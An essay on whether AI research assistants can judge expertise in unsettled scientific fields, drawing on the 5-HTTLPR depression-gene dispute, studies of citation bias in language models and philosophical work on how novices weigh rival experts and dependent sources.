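# Can AI research assistants judge expertise in unsettled scientific fields?

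## What a research assistant has to judge

AI research assistants are programs, built on large language models, that search a scientific literature, read part of it and summarize the state of the field. People use them to learn what scientists know about a drug, a policy or a theory without reading the papers themselves. The assistant has to find and accurately report what experts agree on. When experts disagree, it also has to decide how much weight each source deserves, and the number of papers on each side can be a bad guide.

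The genetics of depression is a clear example. Suppose a reader asks an assistant whether a gene variant called 5-HTTLPR makes people more likely to become depressed after stressful events. The variant is beside the gene for a protein that recycles serotonin, one of the brain's signalling chemicals. In 2003 the psychologist Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported that stress raised the risk of depression among carriers of the variant's short form. By 2018 their paper had more than 8,000 citations. According to *The Genetics of Major Depression*, a 2013 search for work on genetic association and depression returned more than 1,500 articles. By then, researchers had tested almost 200 genes, and few groups agreed with each other.

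Pooling the studies did not end the argument. *Individual biological sensitivity to environmental influences* reports that pooled analyses of 5 and 14 studies found no interaction between the variant and stress. A 2014 analysis of 81 studies did find one, with a p-value of 0.0000009, meaning that chance alone would very rarely produce so strong a pattern. A reader who judged by the number of studies would have sided with the 2014 analysis.

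In 2019 geneticists ran preregistered tests of 18 much-studied candidate genes on samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. They found no clear evidence that 5-HTTLPR or any of the other familiar variants affected depression, alone or in combination with trauma or hardship. The older positive results now seem to have resulted from small samples and selective publication. Among 103 gene-by-environment studies from 2000 to 2009, the median sample was 345 people, and 65% reported a positive result. First-time findings were positive 96% of the time, compared with 27% for attempts to repeat them, and the failed attempts had larger samples than the successful ones. Yet *5HTTLPR Genetic Variant and Major Depressive Disorder*, a 2020 review, concludes that the variants "are involved with several aspects of this disorder", though it acknowledges that not everyone agrees. An assistant that searches today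 can easily retrieve this review along with the other studies.

The assistant could report the claim that appears most often, which is that the variant matters. It could report what the most respected researchers believe, which for years would have led it to a famous paper supporting the same claim. Or it could report the claim with the best support, which is that the variant has no detectable effect. Three terms help distinguish these answers. *Frequency* is how often a claim appears in an assistant's training data or search results. *Reputation* is how widely people believe a source to be competent. *Authority* is how likely a source is to be right on a question because it actually is competent. Authority matters because few readers can weigh the evidence directly. Someone who doesn't know whether 345 people are enough to detect a genetic effect can still do well by following people who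 do know.

On settled questions, an assistant that only counts papers will give the same answer as one that judges them. Fileva, in *What Do Experts Know?*, remarks that it would be hard to find a chemist who doubts that benzene has six carbon atoms joined in a ring. The most common claim about benzene is also the respected one and the true one. Good performance on such questions is therefore little evidence that an assistant is judging papers rather than counting them.

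Paper counts can also rise for reasons unrelated to evidence. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that after researchers began drafting with language models, they posted 36.2% more papers on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN. All three are large archives of papers that have not yet been through peer review. If one camp adopts these tools faster than its rival, its share of the literature grows even if it offers no new arguments.

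### When a field is unsettled

A field is unsettled when competent researchers disagree on its central questions and no accepted test has yet decided between them. Rival camps often disagree even about what would count as a test. When large studies found no effect of the proposed depression genes, the genes' defenders argued that such studies measure depression and stress too crudely to detect one. The 2019 analysts tested this objection with a simulation. They found that even if a coin toss had determined half of the diagnoses and half of the traumatic exposures, their samples would almost certainly have revealed any effect large enough for the small studies to detect. Until somebody does this kind of work, a null result from one camp remains in dispute.

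Without an accepted test, the people who build and evaluate assistants lose their usual check, a known answer. According to *Deep Research*, a survey of these systems by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), evaluators score simple search tasks on whether the system found the right documents and whether its answer matches the correct one. They score long reports on factual accuracy, citations, structure and coverage of key points. A report on 5-HTTLPR could get every sample size right, cite real papers, describe both camps and still back the wrong one, and these measures might not catch the mistake.

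Fileva suggests that laypeople who can't tell which side is right when experts contradict each other should treat all of them as offering expert opinion. Nobody can know something false, so at most one side has knowledge. This is sensible, and an assistant clearly shouldn't present one side's opinion as established fact. But some opinions are better supported than others. Even before 2019, a joint analysis of 38,802 people had failed to find the interaction between 5-HTTLPR and stress. An assistant that said only "experts disagree" would have been correct, but it would have left out which way the evidence was leaning.

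Counting papers and citations fails in different ways depending on how a field is unsettled. In a divided field, established camps have their own students, journals and reviews, so a count mostly measures their size. In a young field there is hardly anything to count, because few claims have been tested and citations have had no time to build up. Its researchers may also arrive with reputations earned on other subjects. When a field is abandoning its majority view, the old papers still outnumber those that refute them, because papers stay in the archive after their authors change their minds.

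Research on 5-HTTLPR and stress passed through all of these conditions. It was young in 2003, divided by 2013 and in retreat after 2019, and the 2003 paper deserved different weight as the field changed. A minority that is about to win can look much the same from outside as one that is wrong, so this history is not a reason for an assistant to favour dissenters.

### How a deep research agent works

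A deep research agent is a language-model system that plans searches, reads what it finds and writes a report with citations. *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents* (Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2026) describes this work as a loop. The model writes a search query, and a search engine returns pages. The model summarizes those pages in notes, updates its conclusions, and either searches again or writes the report.

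Many systems divide this work among several instances of a model. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes a research tool in which a lead agent splits up the question and sends subagents to search in parallel. In *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026), an orchestrator sets search tasks, and readers extract passages with their citations. An aggregator then merges the passages for each task into a short report, and a writer combines these reports into the final one.

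Frequency and reputation can influence the outcome through the training data, before the first search. When a model names papers from memory, it tends to name famous ones. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) audited model-generated references that turned out to be real. Their median citation count was between 359 and 1,132, depending on the model, whereas the typical paper in the four fields studied had 50 to 100. For two of the models, at least 90% of the references were free to read, compared with 50 to 55% of the published literature, perhaps because the papers in training data are mostly free ones. Earlier experiments summarised in *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) also found a strong preference for highly cited work and prestigious venues.

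Next, the assistant has to decide how to word its query. Searches for "5-HTTLPR stress depression association" and "5-HTTLPR failed replication" will return different selections from the same literature, and a model that became familiar with the association in training may be more likely to write the first. Zhai and colleagues note that different phrasings can lead to vastly different documents, which is one reason the same question can produce different reports on different runs.

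The search engine then ranks what it finds. Google Scholar weighs the full text of a document, where it appeared, who wrote it, and how often and how recently other scholars have cited it. Reputation and citation counts thus shape the reading list before the model reads anything. General web search can rank poor sources above authoritative ones. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2025, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, that their early agents consistently chose content farms, sites that publish cheaply produced text designed to rank well in searches, over more authoritative academic PDFs and personal blogs that ranked lower. Adding guidance about source quality to the agents' instructions helped, but telling a content farm from an academic paper takes much less judgement than choosing between two academic papers.

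Compression can discard the details an agent needs to weigh conflicting findings. If the agent notes only that one study found a link and another did not, a study of 345 people and a study of 400,000 get one line each, and five small studies get five lines. Such details can also be lost when the agent draws its conclusions. In the formal model that Zhai and colleagues use, the agent's state of knowledge is a string of ones and zeros, with a one for each finding that the evidence so far supports. The model is an abstraction built to measure how much runs vary, and real agents can keep richer notes. In a disputed literature, they need to, because a finding and its denial would both get a one, and the string would not record how strong the support for each was or where it came from.

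Writing introduces its own bias towards well-known work and away from criticism. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, removed the citing sentences from 1,746 recent papers on language processing and had six models write replacements. The models saw the paper's title, the section heading and the neighbouring sentences. The works they chose had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the human authors' choices. The models used 10.7% to 17.2% of their citations to contrast or dispute, compared with 19% for human authors. They replaced 12.5% to 31.1% of critical sentences with supportive ones, and 3.6% to 7.6% of supportive sentences with critical ones. These tendencies are awkward in an unsettled field because human authors tended to direct their critical citations at newer and less famous work. Good retrieval might correct them, since the models in this experiment had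 no search results to draw on.

There is some evidence that people who use a language model as a search aid may read more widely. Kusumegi and colleagues looked at which arXiv papers people opened after February 2023, when Microsoft added a language model to its search engine, Bing. Compared with visitors from Google, Bing users moved towards newer papers with fewer citations, and they opened books 26.3% more often. After researchers began writing with language models, the works they cited had slightly less citation impact than before. The data end in June 2024, before deep research agents were in wide use, and people were still choosing what to read and cite. The results are therefore compatible with the finding that models lean towards famous papers when they choose by themselves.

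### Expertise and the reputation for it

To give weight to authority, a research assistant has to distinguish expertise from fame. In *Experts*, a philosophical paper on how laypeople should choose between rival specialists, Goldman (2001) defines an expert in a domain as someone who has a substantial body of true beliefs about it, well beyond what most people have, and the skill to use them to reach true answers to new questions. Someone who is only slightly less wrong than a badly misinformed public does not qualify. The skill with new questions matters most in an unsettled field, where no one can yet look up the disputed answer.

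Goldman contrasts this with the reputational expert, whom people widely believe to be an expert "whether or not he really is one". Grundmann points out in *Experts* that an unrecognised genius has no reputation for expertise, while a charlatan has one without the competence. A reputation can also outlast the good judgement that earned it. Grundmann's example is Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that a virus causes AIDS. Citation counts have the further defect that controversial papers and survey articles attract especially many citations. Some of the 8,000 citations to the 2003 depression paper came from people who thought it was wrong.

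Grundmann rejects Goldman's definition with a counterexample that closely fits AI assistants. Max knows no advanced mathematics, but his friend Andrew is a world-famous mathematician who answers any question at once. Max can therefore give true answers to all kinds of mathematical questions, but he still isn't an expert. Grundmann would instead define an expert as someone who has more of the relevant evidence than most people, reasons better from it, and is sufficiently competent as a result. Max is as reliable as Andrew, so a reader who only wants the right answer may not care about the difference until another famous mathematician contradicts Andrew. Max then has no way of his own to decide between them.

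Goldman makes a related distinction between a field's primary questions, such as whether the variant affects depression, and its secondary questions, such as what evidence exists and what prominent researchers make of it. Someone who has mastered only the secondary questions is an expert only in a weak sense, and may be largely wrong about the primary ones. An assistant can gain this weak expertise by reading, and the usual ways of scoring its reports mostly test for it. Judging which camp is right requires either expertise on the primary questions or a sound way of recognising that expertise in others. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice could use for this.

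## How a novice can tell which expert to trust

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a layman can tell a real doctor from someone who only claims to be one. Goldman works on a harder version, which he calls the novice/2-expert problem. Two people who both appear to be experts contradict each other, and a layperson with no opinions on the subject, or none worth relying on, has to decide which of them deserves more trust. A scientist could check how often each rival agrees with things the scientist already knows, a method that the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls calibration, but a novice doesn't know enough about the subject to do this.

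The philosopher John Hardwig concluded that laypeople's trust in experts is blind. Others hold that people may believe whatever they hear unless they have a reason not to, but this doesn't help when two experts contradict each other. Goldman compares the novice to a juror, who did not see the crime but can still find out whether each witness was at the scene and had good eyesight. He proposes five sources of evidence that might help a novice judge scientists in a similar way: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people in a position to judge expertise, the scientists' interests and biases, and their track records.

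### What the arguments reveal

Much of what an expert says is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot check whether it is true. He calls the statements a novice can check exoteric. A novice who could verify an expert's premises and see that they support the conclusion would have what Goldman calls direct justification for believing it. This rarely happens. Even when the novice understands the evidence, the other expert usually disputes it or how much it proves.

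Indirect justification comes from watching how the experts argue. Suppose one expert rebuts every piece of evidence the other offers, and the other never manages a rebuttal in return. A plausible explanation is that the first expert knows more and is therefore more likely to be right. This gives the novice a reason to think that the expert has good reasons, even though the novice can't judge the reasons or the rebuttals. Goldman adds that quick, smooth replies may suggest mastery, but he calls this a much weaker sign because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can reply the same way.

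In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, Anderson (2011) looks for dialogic irrationality, which means repeating a claim after someone has publicly refuted it, without responding to the refutation. Her example is a person who denies evolution and says that there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist answers with the ancestors of whales, whose hind limbs shrink and nostrils move to the top of the head over time. If the denier just repeats the claim, any listener can see that this is not an answer. But the test only identifies careless opponents, because a more resourceful denier could say that two of the animals were reptiles, which is false but has the form of an answer.

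Grundmann doubts that skill in debate deserves much weight. He describes a 2019 German dispute over nitrogen oxides, the pollutants in diesel exhaust. The national society of lung specialists had argued, from an analysis of 400 papers, that the gases harm elderly and ill people even below the legal limit. Dieter Köhler, a chest physician, replied with 113 co-signers that smokers inhale far more and do not die within months. On a television talk show, Köhler was quick and his argument fit common sense, while the epidemiologist opposite him argued awkwardly and cited many studies. Viewers found Köhler slightly more convincing, though he had never done research on nitrogen oxides and the great majority of specialists sided with his opponent. The case is strong evidence against judging experts by polish. It is weaker evidence against Goldman's main idea, because a talk show is too short to reveal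 whose objections go unanswered over several years.

A novice may also be hearing a version of the argument that the expert has simplified on purpose. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, turn Goldman's problem round and ask what an honest, competent expert should say to a public made up of different kinds of novice. In their model, novices differ in whether they can follow complex reasoning and in whether they recognise a trustworthy source. The expert has to choose between a complex, accurate message and a simple, inaccurate one:

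- The complex message persuades people who can follow it and trust the source. It alienates people who can do neither.
- The simple message persuades people who trust the source but can't follow complex reasoning. It alienates people who see the inaccuracy and don't trust the source.

Everyone else ignores the message. H stands for people who can follow complex reasoning and L for those who can't, with a plus sign for people who trust the source and a minus sign for people who don't. The complex message gains (H+) − (L−) people, and the simple one gains (L+) − (H−). The complex message therefore does better exactly when (H+) + (H−) is larger than (L+) + (L−), that is, when most of the public can follow it. The choice doesn't depend on how many people trust the expert. These reactions are assumed, not measured, and the model weights them equally. But it shows why an inaccuracy in a public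 statement, such as a blanket instruction to wear masks, is poor evidence that the expert behind it is incompetent.

### Agreement, credentials and interests

If each expert is somewhat reliable, many of them should be unlikely to make the same mistake, so a novice has some reason to side with the larger group. Goldman's counterexample is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as accurate as the guru, but a novice learns nothing new from the fact that a thousand of them agree with him. Another scientist's agreement is further evidence only if that scientist had some chance of catching a mistake, for example by running a separate experiment or thinking of objections the first scientist had missed. A small group of reliable experts who think for themselves can therefore outweigh a large group.

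Anderson relies more on consensus and tries to show that ordinary people can find it. She ranks sources on an eight-step ladder, from laypeople through scientists in other fields to leaders of the relevant field, and tells readers to look for surveys of the literature, surveys of experts and statements from scientific academies. She tests the method on climate change, using only Wikipedia and the pages it links to. Among climatologists who actively published on climate change, 97% agreed that human activity contributes significantly to warming. Dissenters claimed 31,072 signatures on a petition, but only 3,697 of the signers, about 12%, said they had a degree in atmospheric, environmental or earth science. When *Scientific American* sampled 30 signers who said they had doctorates in climate science, it found one active researcher.

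This is a convincing demonstration for a question on which experts agree. Where there is no consensus, Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgment. Grundmann thinks novices should first accept working members of the scientific community as minimal experts, and then follow whatever most of them agree on. His rule, too, gives no answer when that community is split.

Goldman points out that credentials are partly another form of agreement among experts. Established scientists certify trainees who have mastered the methods and know or believe the propositions that those scientists consider fundamental. In a field that disagrees about its fundamentals, a doctorate may be better evidence of which camp trained someone than of whether that camp is right. Grundmann also notes that peer reviewers accept papers because they seem important and well argued, which doesn't guarantee that they are true.

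People also read credentials selectively. In experiments by Dan Kahan and colleagues that Anderson cites, participants judged whether authors with strong academic credentials were trustworthy experts. When an author called global warming a high risk, 89% of participants with egalitarian and communitarian values said yes, compared with 23% of those with hierarchical and individualist values. When the same authors called it a low risk, the figures were 51% and 86%. Many participants seem to have judged the expert by the conclusion, which is the reverse of what Goldman's novice is supposed to do.

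A novice can often discover an expert's interests more easily than the expert's competence. Goldman cites work by Friedberg and colleagues (1999) on published reports about new cancer drugs. Of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38% had unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This gap is a good reason to trust the company reports less, though it can't show which reports are wrong, and companies may have chosen more promising drugs to study. Comparing experts' interests also doesn't help when both experts have something to gain. Goldman worries most about biases that a whole field shares, such as overstating its evidence to outsiders to win funding, because the other experts a novice might consult would have the same bias.

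### Track records

Goldman thinks an expert's past success may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that novices can check some of an expert's past answers even if they couldn't have answered the questions themselves, because a statement can be esoteric (only experts can judge it) at one time and exoteric (novices can judge it too) at another. In 2000, an ordinary person could only guess whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. On that day, anyone in Santa Fe can look up and see. If someone's predictions of this kind keep coming true, a novice can infer that the person has some special way of knowing, without understanding what it is.

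A novice can judge a doctor by whether patients recover, or a mechanic by whether repairs work. Someone may answer a yes-or-no question correctly by luck, but luck is unlikely to explain choosing the right medicine out of tens of thousands. Once novices have checked the records of a few experts, they can extend their trust to the students those experts trained, who probably picked up some of their skill, and to other researchers the experts vouch for.

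Goldman admits that novices can rarely get the records they need. Grundmann adds that history, mathematics, philosophy and much of biology do not make predictions of this kind, and that scientists often confirm predictions through laboratory results that laypeople can't interpret.

It's also possible that neither expert has a record worth trusting. Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that expert judgments under uncertainty are often no more accurate than those of novices, or than chance, and asks elsewhere whether anyone would trust a thermometer that was right 55% of the time. He collects experiments in which experts show the same biases as everyone else. The order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas affects their verdicts, and an initial figure sways estate agents' valuations much as it sways students'. These experiments don't show that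 experts are generally as inaccurate as novices, since an overconfident astronomer can still be right about an eclipse. But they are a good reason to compare each expert with a simple baseline as well as with the other expert. If both do no better than guessing, the novice has no reason to follow either.

Even complete and correctly graded records can mislead. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated a community of scientists trying to work out how often a biased coin lands heads, choosing among six answers from never to always in steps of 20 percentage points. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and updates their beliefs, some more sloppily than others. They also forecast the next toss and are scored on the forecast. Someone who gives heads a 30% chance scores 0.91 if the coin lands tails and 0.51 if heads. A scientist's average score is their track record, which everyone can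 see. In one version of the model the scientists form their beliefs alone, while in the other they also move towards the beliefs of colleagues with the best records.

Listening to the most successful colleagues made the community less accurate. It also made recognition, meaning how much other scientists rely on someone, a much worse guide to accuracy. The best early records partly reflect luck. Other scientists copy the lucky ones, everyone's beliefs converge, and the records then hardly separate good scientists from bad ones, because people with similar beliefs make similar forecasts. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, a scientist who forecasts 72% scores on average only 0.0004 points fewer per toss than one who forecasts 70%, a difference that would take thousands of tosses to notice.

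Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited until the 51st toss before listening to anyone, and less when half of them chose their informants at random. Huang's agents are all scientists with evidence of their own, so the model doesn't test novices directly. But novices often trust whoever the scientific community recognises, and here the community recognised the wrong people. Other models are more encouraging. In one by Bruner and Holman, scientists slowly learn from experience whom to consult, and the unreliable ones end up consulting the reliable ones. A reputation that forms quickly from a few early successes therefore deserves particular suspicion.

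### Does it take an expert to apply the criteria?

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (Levy, 2024, in *Erkenntnis*) is the most thorough objection to Goldman's programme. Levy agrees that the five sources distinguish good experts from bad ones, but argues that novices can't apply them where it matters, because each one raises a question that only insiders can answer. Novices need knowledge of the subject to tell whether a rebuttal is sound or just well delivered. They also need it to tell whether a consensus reflects evidence or groupthink, since scientists properly depend on each other's data and theories, and how much dependence is healthy varies even between branches of one discipline. Climate scientists need grants and prestige, so a novice who looks for distorting incentives will find some on both sides. Rival experts may even disagree about whether a past prediction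 succeeded.

Levy compares the novice's position to epistemic trespassing, in which an expert in one field judges a question in another. Philosophers generally regard such judgments as unreliable, and a novice who judges between experts knows even less than the trespasser. Levy thinks people use the criteria only to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the major universities will trust the people they hire, while someone who trusts a think tank that denies climate change can check credentials just as carefully and reach the opposite conclusion. Neither would discover by checking more carefully that their initial trust was misplaced.

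The best reply is that the chain of trust can begin with something anyone can observe, such as an eclipse or a repaired engine, and spread from there in the way Goldman describes. Levy concedes in a footnote that judging between two finished answers arguably takes less expertise than producing one, because the judge can build on whatever both sides accept. On this view a novice needs only some firm starting point. Levy answers that when a record is easy to check, people have already checked it and settled the dispute, so the disputes that last are the ones with no such starting point.

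The dispute over 5-HTTLPR is a useful test because its outcome is now fairly clear. By 2010 there was already reason for doubt, since most attempts to repeat positive findings had failed, and the failed attempts tended to be larger. A reader needs some statistics, but no genetics, to see why this matters. The dispute still went on for years, so Levy is wrong to suggest that usable evidence would have ended it. But he is right about the next step, because a novice had no good way to assess the defenders' complaint about crude measurement until the 2019 simulation. General knowledge would have been enough to make a novice lean towards the sceptics, but not to settle the matter. One case chosen with hindsight can't show how often such a lean would be correct.

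Levy also sets a higher standard than an assistant has to meet. He asks whether the criteria could correct someone who trusts the wrong institutions, whereas an assistant's weights are useful if they are right more often than a count of papers would be. Levy accepts, for instance, that long lines of training and citation distinguish reliable experts from cranks, and doubts only that they expose sophisticated imitators. But this concession helps little in an unsettled field, where people on both sides usually have respectable teachers and long publication lists.

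### A language model in the novice's place

Goldman's novices remain novices because they lack the time, money or ability to learn the subject. A language model is much less limited in these ways. It can read technical papers in almost any field, recompute a reported statistic, check whether a cited work supports the sentence that cites it, and review hundreds of careers in the time a person needs to review one. A model therefore has much of whatever expertise is needed to apply the criteria.

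Unlike Goldman's novice, a model already has beliefs, which it absorbed in training, partly from the literature it now has to judge. It could therefore fall into calibration, trusting the researchers who agree with what it already believes. If those beliefs reflect how often each claim appeared in its training data, the larger camp benefits twice, first when the model forms its beliefs and again when it uses them to grade the experts. A model trained on the literature of 2012 would probably have rated the defenders of 5-HTTLPR as the sounder scientists. Kahan's participants made a similar mistake when they judged experts by their conclusions.

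An assistant can also avoid judging altogether. Reporters have to choose between experts every day, and *How to think about journalism in a world of experts* (Time, 2025) describes how they commonly avoid this by attributing each claim to a source, who then takes on the burden of proof. The media scholar Matt Carlson observes that this spares the journalist the "extra labour of adjudicating". An assistant can likewise write a report with a correct citation for every sentence without judging which experts to trust.

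When it does judge, a model can attempt direct justification far more often than a layperson can. It could calculate whether a study of 345 people had a reasonable chance of detecting an effect of the size it reported. It can read the full paper, so it depends less on the expert's simplified message to the public. Anderson's test is also more powerful when applied to a whole literature instead of a single conversation. A model can take an objection published in 2010 and check in later papers whether the researchers it was aimed at answered it, ignored it or changed their claims. How quickly anyone replies on television doesn't matter. The test is still hard to apply because serious rivals usually do answer each other, and their answers often depend on premises that nobody has established, such as how accurately a questionnaire has to measure stress.

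Experts in an unsettled field don't agree on the main question, but rival camps may still agree on narrower points. Two groups that disagree about a gene may both accept that small studies produce many false positives, and a model can use that agreement to assess their claims. It can also look for people in Anderson's category of collateral expertise, such as statisticians who have examined the field's methods and have no stake in its conclusions. And it can trace shared supervisors, co-authors and datasets to estimate how many separate lines of evidence support each position. It would still have to answer Levy's question of how much dependence is normal in that field.

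A model can easily look up a researcher's prizes, posts and citations, but in a divided field each camp mostly honours its own members. It is more informative when rivals use a researcher's data, adopt their methods or concede their criticisms, because rivals have a reason to withhold approval. Levy's warning about trespassing applies fully to researchers who bring a reputation from another subject into a young field.

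A model could compare funding and conclusions across an entire literature, as Friedberg and colleagues did for cancer drugs. The comparison is useful when one side has a financial stake that the other lacks. In many academic disputes, though, both sides have built careers on their answers, and papers do not list that as a conflict of interest.

A novice can't use track records on the disputed question, because no accepted test has shown which answers were right. This is the most serious loss, and the most promising substitute is a researcher's record on related questions that the field has since resolved. A model could search the researcher's old papers for dated predictions, keep those that later evidence decided to the satisfaction of both camps, and compare them with what other researchers were saying at the time. It should give little credit for predictions that everybody made. It should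 also consider how hard the questions were, since Huang notes that a top scientist who takes on only the most difficult problems may have a worse record than a weaker colleague.

The main obstacle is that such records will usually be short. Someone who answers ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin has about a one in six chance of getting at least seven right. Among a hundred researchers who were only guessing, around seventeen would have records that good, and an assistant looking for the best predictors would pick them out. Huang's simulation shows how much damage can follow when others copy people like this. Precise predictions help, for the reason Goldman gives: it is much harder to correctly predict the size of an effect by luck than to correctly predict that it exists.

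Methods have track records too, often longer than any individual's. Repeat studies of 5-HTTLPR had a poor success rate, which was a reason to doubt the next positive finding of the same kind, whoever had published it. A model could compile success rates for many types of study, and these may be the best evidence available in a young field, where hardly anyone has a personal record.

Judging experts by their records on nearby resolved questions depends on which questions count as nearby. Peter Duesberg did distinguished work on viruses but was wrong about the cause of AIDS, which must have looked like a closely related subject. An assistant can test for this instead of relying on intuition. It can take researchers who made predictions on several resolved questions and check whether those who were right about one tended to be right about the others. If they were not, the assistant should give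 their records little weight in judging who is right in the current dispute.

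## When the number of agreeing sources is evidence

Most researchers' track records are too short to separate skill from luck. The number of sources supporting each side is another possible guide, but it can mislead, as in the case of the guru's thousand followers. Goldman uses a short probability argument to show when another source adds evidence.

### What a second source adds

The calculation is easiest in odds. A claim with a probability of 3/4 has odds of 3 to 1. When a source endorses a claim, a reader can update the claim's odds by multiplying them by the source's likelihood ratio. That ratio is the probability that the source would endorse the claim if it were true, divided by the probability that the source would endorse it if it were false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. A source that endorses 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones has a ratio of 9, so its endorsement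 raises even odds to 9 to 1.

Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, imagines an onlooker at a logic exam who peeks at the answers of two good students, Beth and Chad. If they agree, the likelihood ratio for both answers together is:

(ratio for Beth's answer) × (ratio for Chad's answer, given Beth's)

The second factor is the probability that Chad agrees with Beth when she is right, divided by the probability that he agrees with her when she is wrong. If Chad copies Beth blindly, both probabilities are 1, so the factor is 1 and his answer adds no evidence. Goldman's example of this is a guru and a follower. He points out that a follower who repeats the guru only 80% of the time, or 40%, still adds no evidence if the percentage is the same for the guru's true and false beliefs.

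Chad's answer can be worthless even when Chad is reliable. In another of Barnett's cases, Chad rolls a die. He copies Beth's answer if he rolls one to five and writes the opposite if he rolls a six. Beth is usually right, so Chad is too. But someone who has already seen Beth's answer learns from Chad's only whether he rolled a six.

Beth's and Chad's answers are independent if, once we fix what the right answer is, Beth's answer makes Chad's no more or less likely. Independent answers can still be related. If Beth and Chad are each right five times in six, they will agree at least two thirds of the time even if they have never met, because both are usually right. If their answers are independent, their likelihood ratios of 5 multiply to 25, and Chad's agreement raises the probability that Beth is right from 0.83 to 0.96.

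Readers rarely know how a field's members formed their opinions, so they need a default assumption. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, we may treat experts as independent and count them. Goldman replied that people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third parties, even if they never influence each other. This seems right for scientific literatures, whose authors share supervisors, datasets and textbooks. Assuming that everybody copies would be just as wrong, and Goldman accepts that scientists who criticise each other's work are usually independent to some degree.

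### One expert against ten pages

Suppose an assistant starts from even odds on a claim. One expert supports it, with a likelihood ratio of 9, meaning that the expert is nine times as likely to support the claim if it is true as if it is false. Ten web pages reject it, but all ten copied a single source that is twice as likely to reject the claim if it is false as if it is true. The assistant should multiply the odds by 9 and divide them by 2, which gives odds of 9 to 2, or a probability of about 0.82. If it mistakes the pages for ten independent sources, it will divide by 2 ten times, which gives odds of 9 to 1,024, or a probability under 0.01.

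The number of agreeing sources matters as well as the expert's quality. Four independent sources, each with a ratio of 2, would have a combined ratio of 16 and would outweigh the expert.

Most real literatures are somewhere between pure copying and full independence. Suppose one of the ten pages is the original. Each of the other nine authors either copied it or investigated the question alone, in which case they had a two in three chance of getting it right. If all ten pages reject the claim, its probability depends on how common copying was:

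| Chance that each author copied | Likelihood ratio of each further page | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.82 |
| 90% | 1.04 | 0.77 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.66 |
| 60% | 1.18 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 0.38 |
| 0% | 2 | under 0.01 |

When authors copy 60% of the time, the ten pages together carry as much weight as the expert. A little independence in each page adds up across nine pages, so an assistant that finds some copying shouldn't discard all but one page.

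Mediocre sources that agree perfectly usually have a common origin, so even if the assistant doesn't know whether the pages are copies, their unanimity suggests that they are. Ten independent authors who are each right two times in three would all reject a false claim less than 2% of the time, while ten copies always agree. If the assistant initially considers complete copying and complete independence equally likely, the ten rejections should leave the claim's probability at 0.81, almost the same as if it knew the pages were copies.

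Review articles create a less obvious kind of double counting. Barnett describes a student, Dawn, who asks three reliable friends for their answers and adopts the most popular one. If each friend is independently right five times in six, Dawn will be right about 93% of the time, more often than any of them. But her answer adds no information for someone who has already seen her friends' answers. Similarly, a review whose conclusion follows the majority of the studies it covers may be the best single document in a field, but an assistant that has counted those studies shouldn't also count the review.

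### Followers who choose whom to follow

Goldman's principle holds that when we know people's opinions depend entirely on each other, only one of those opinions should influence us. Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that this is "not in general true", because many real followers of a guru are more selective than the ones Goldman describes, who would believe anything the guru said.

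In *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alves and Posselt explain Coady's argument with a weather forecast. A meteorologist predicts a cold day in Porto Alegre, and several sensible people believe it only because the meteorologist said so. They may know nothing about forecasting, but they know how the meteorologist's earlier forecasts turned out. Their trust is therefore evidence that the meteorologist is good, and so that the day will be cold. The followers in Coady's argument have what philosophers call meta-expertise, the ability to recognise experts.

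An example with invented numbers illustrates the size of this effect. Suppose a newcomer to the city thinks the meteorologist is equally likely to be good, and right 90% of the time, or useless, and right half the time. If cold and mild days were equally likely beforehand, a forecast of cold raises the probability of a cold day from 0.50 to 0.70. A neighbour who knows the city's forecasters repeats what good ones say 80% of the time and what useless ones say 20% of the time. If this neighbour repeats the forecast, the probability rises to 0.82, even though the neighbour never looked at the sky. A second neighbour who judges forecasters independently and also repeats it would raise the probability to 0.88. More neighbours like these could not raise it above 0.90, because they are vouching for the meteorologist, and even a good meteorologist is wrong 10% of the time.

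This example is consistent with Goldman's formula. False forecasts come disproportionately from useless forecasters, whom the neighbour tends to ignore, so the neighbour is about 1.95 times as likely to repeat a true forecast as a false one. That ratio is the second factor in the formula. Coady is right that someone can depend entirely on another person for an opinion and still add evidence, but such a follower isn't blind in the probabilistic sense.

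Barnett reaches a similar verdict by asking what the onlooker could have predicted. Suppose Chad copies Beth's answer only if he judges her to be good at logic. If the onlooker doesn't know Chad's judgement in advance, the copied answer is informative because it reveals that he thinks Beth is good at logic. If the onlooker already knows this, the copied answer adds nothing. The onlooker would have exactly the same reason to trust Beth if Chad were ill on the day of the exam and copied nothing.

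Coady's argument is therefore stronger when followers know something about a source that the reader doesn't, and would have refused to follow a worse one. Goldman's is stronger when the reader already knows how good the source is, or when the followers would have followed whoever was in charge. In the example of the ten pages, the source has a known likelihood ratio of 2, so the copies add no evidence and Goldman's answer is correct.

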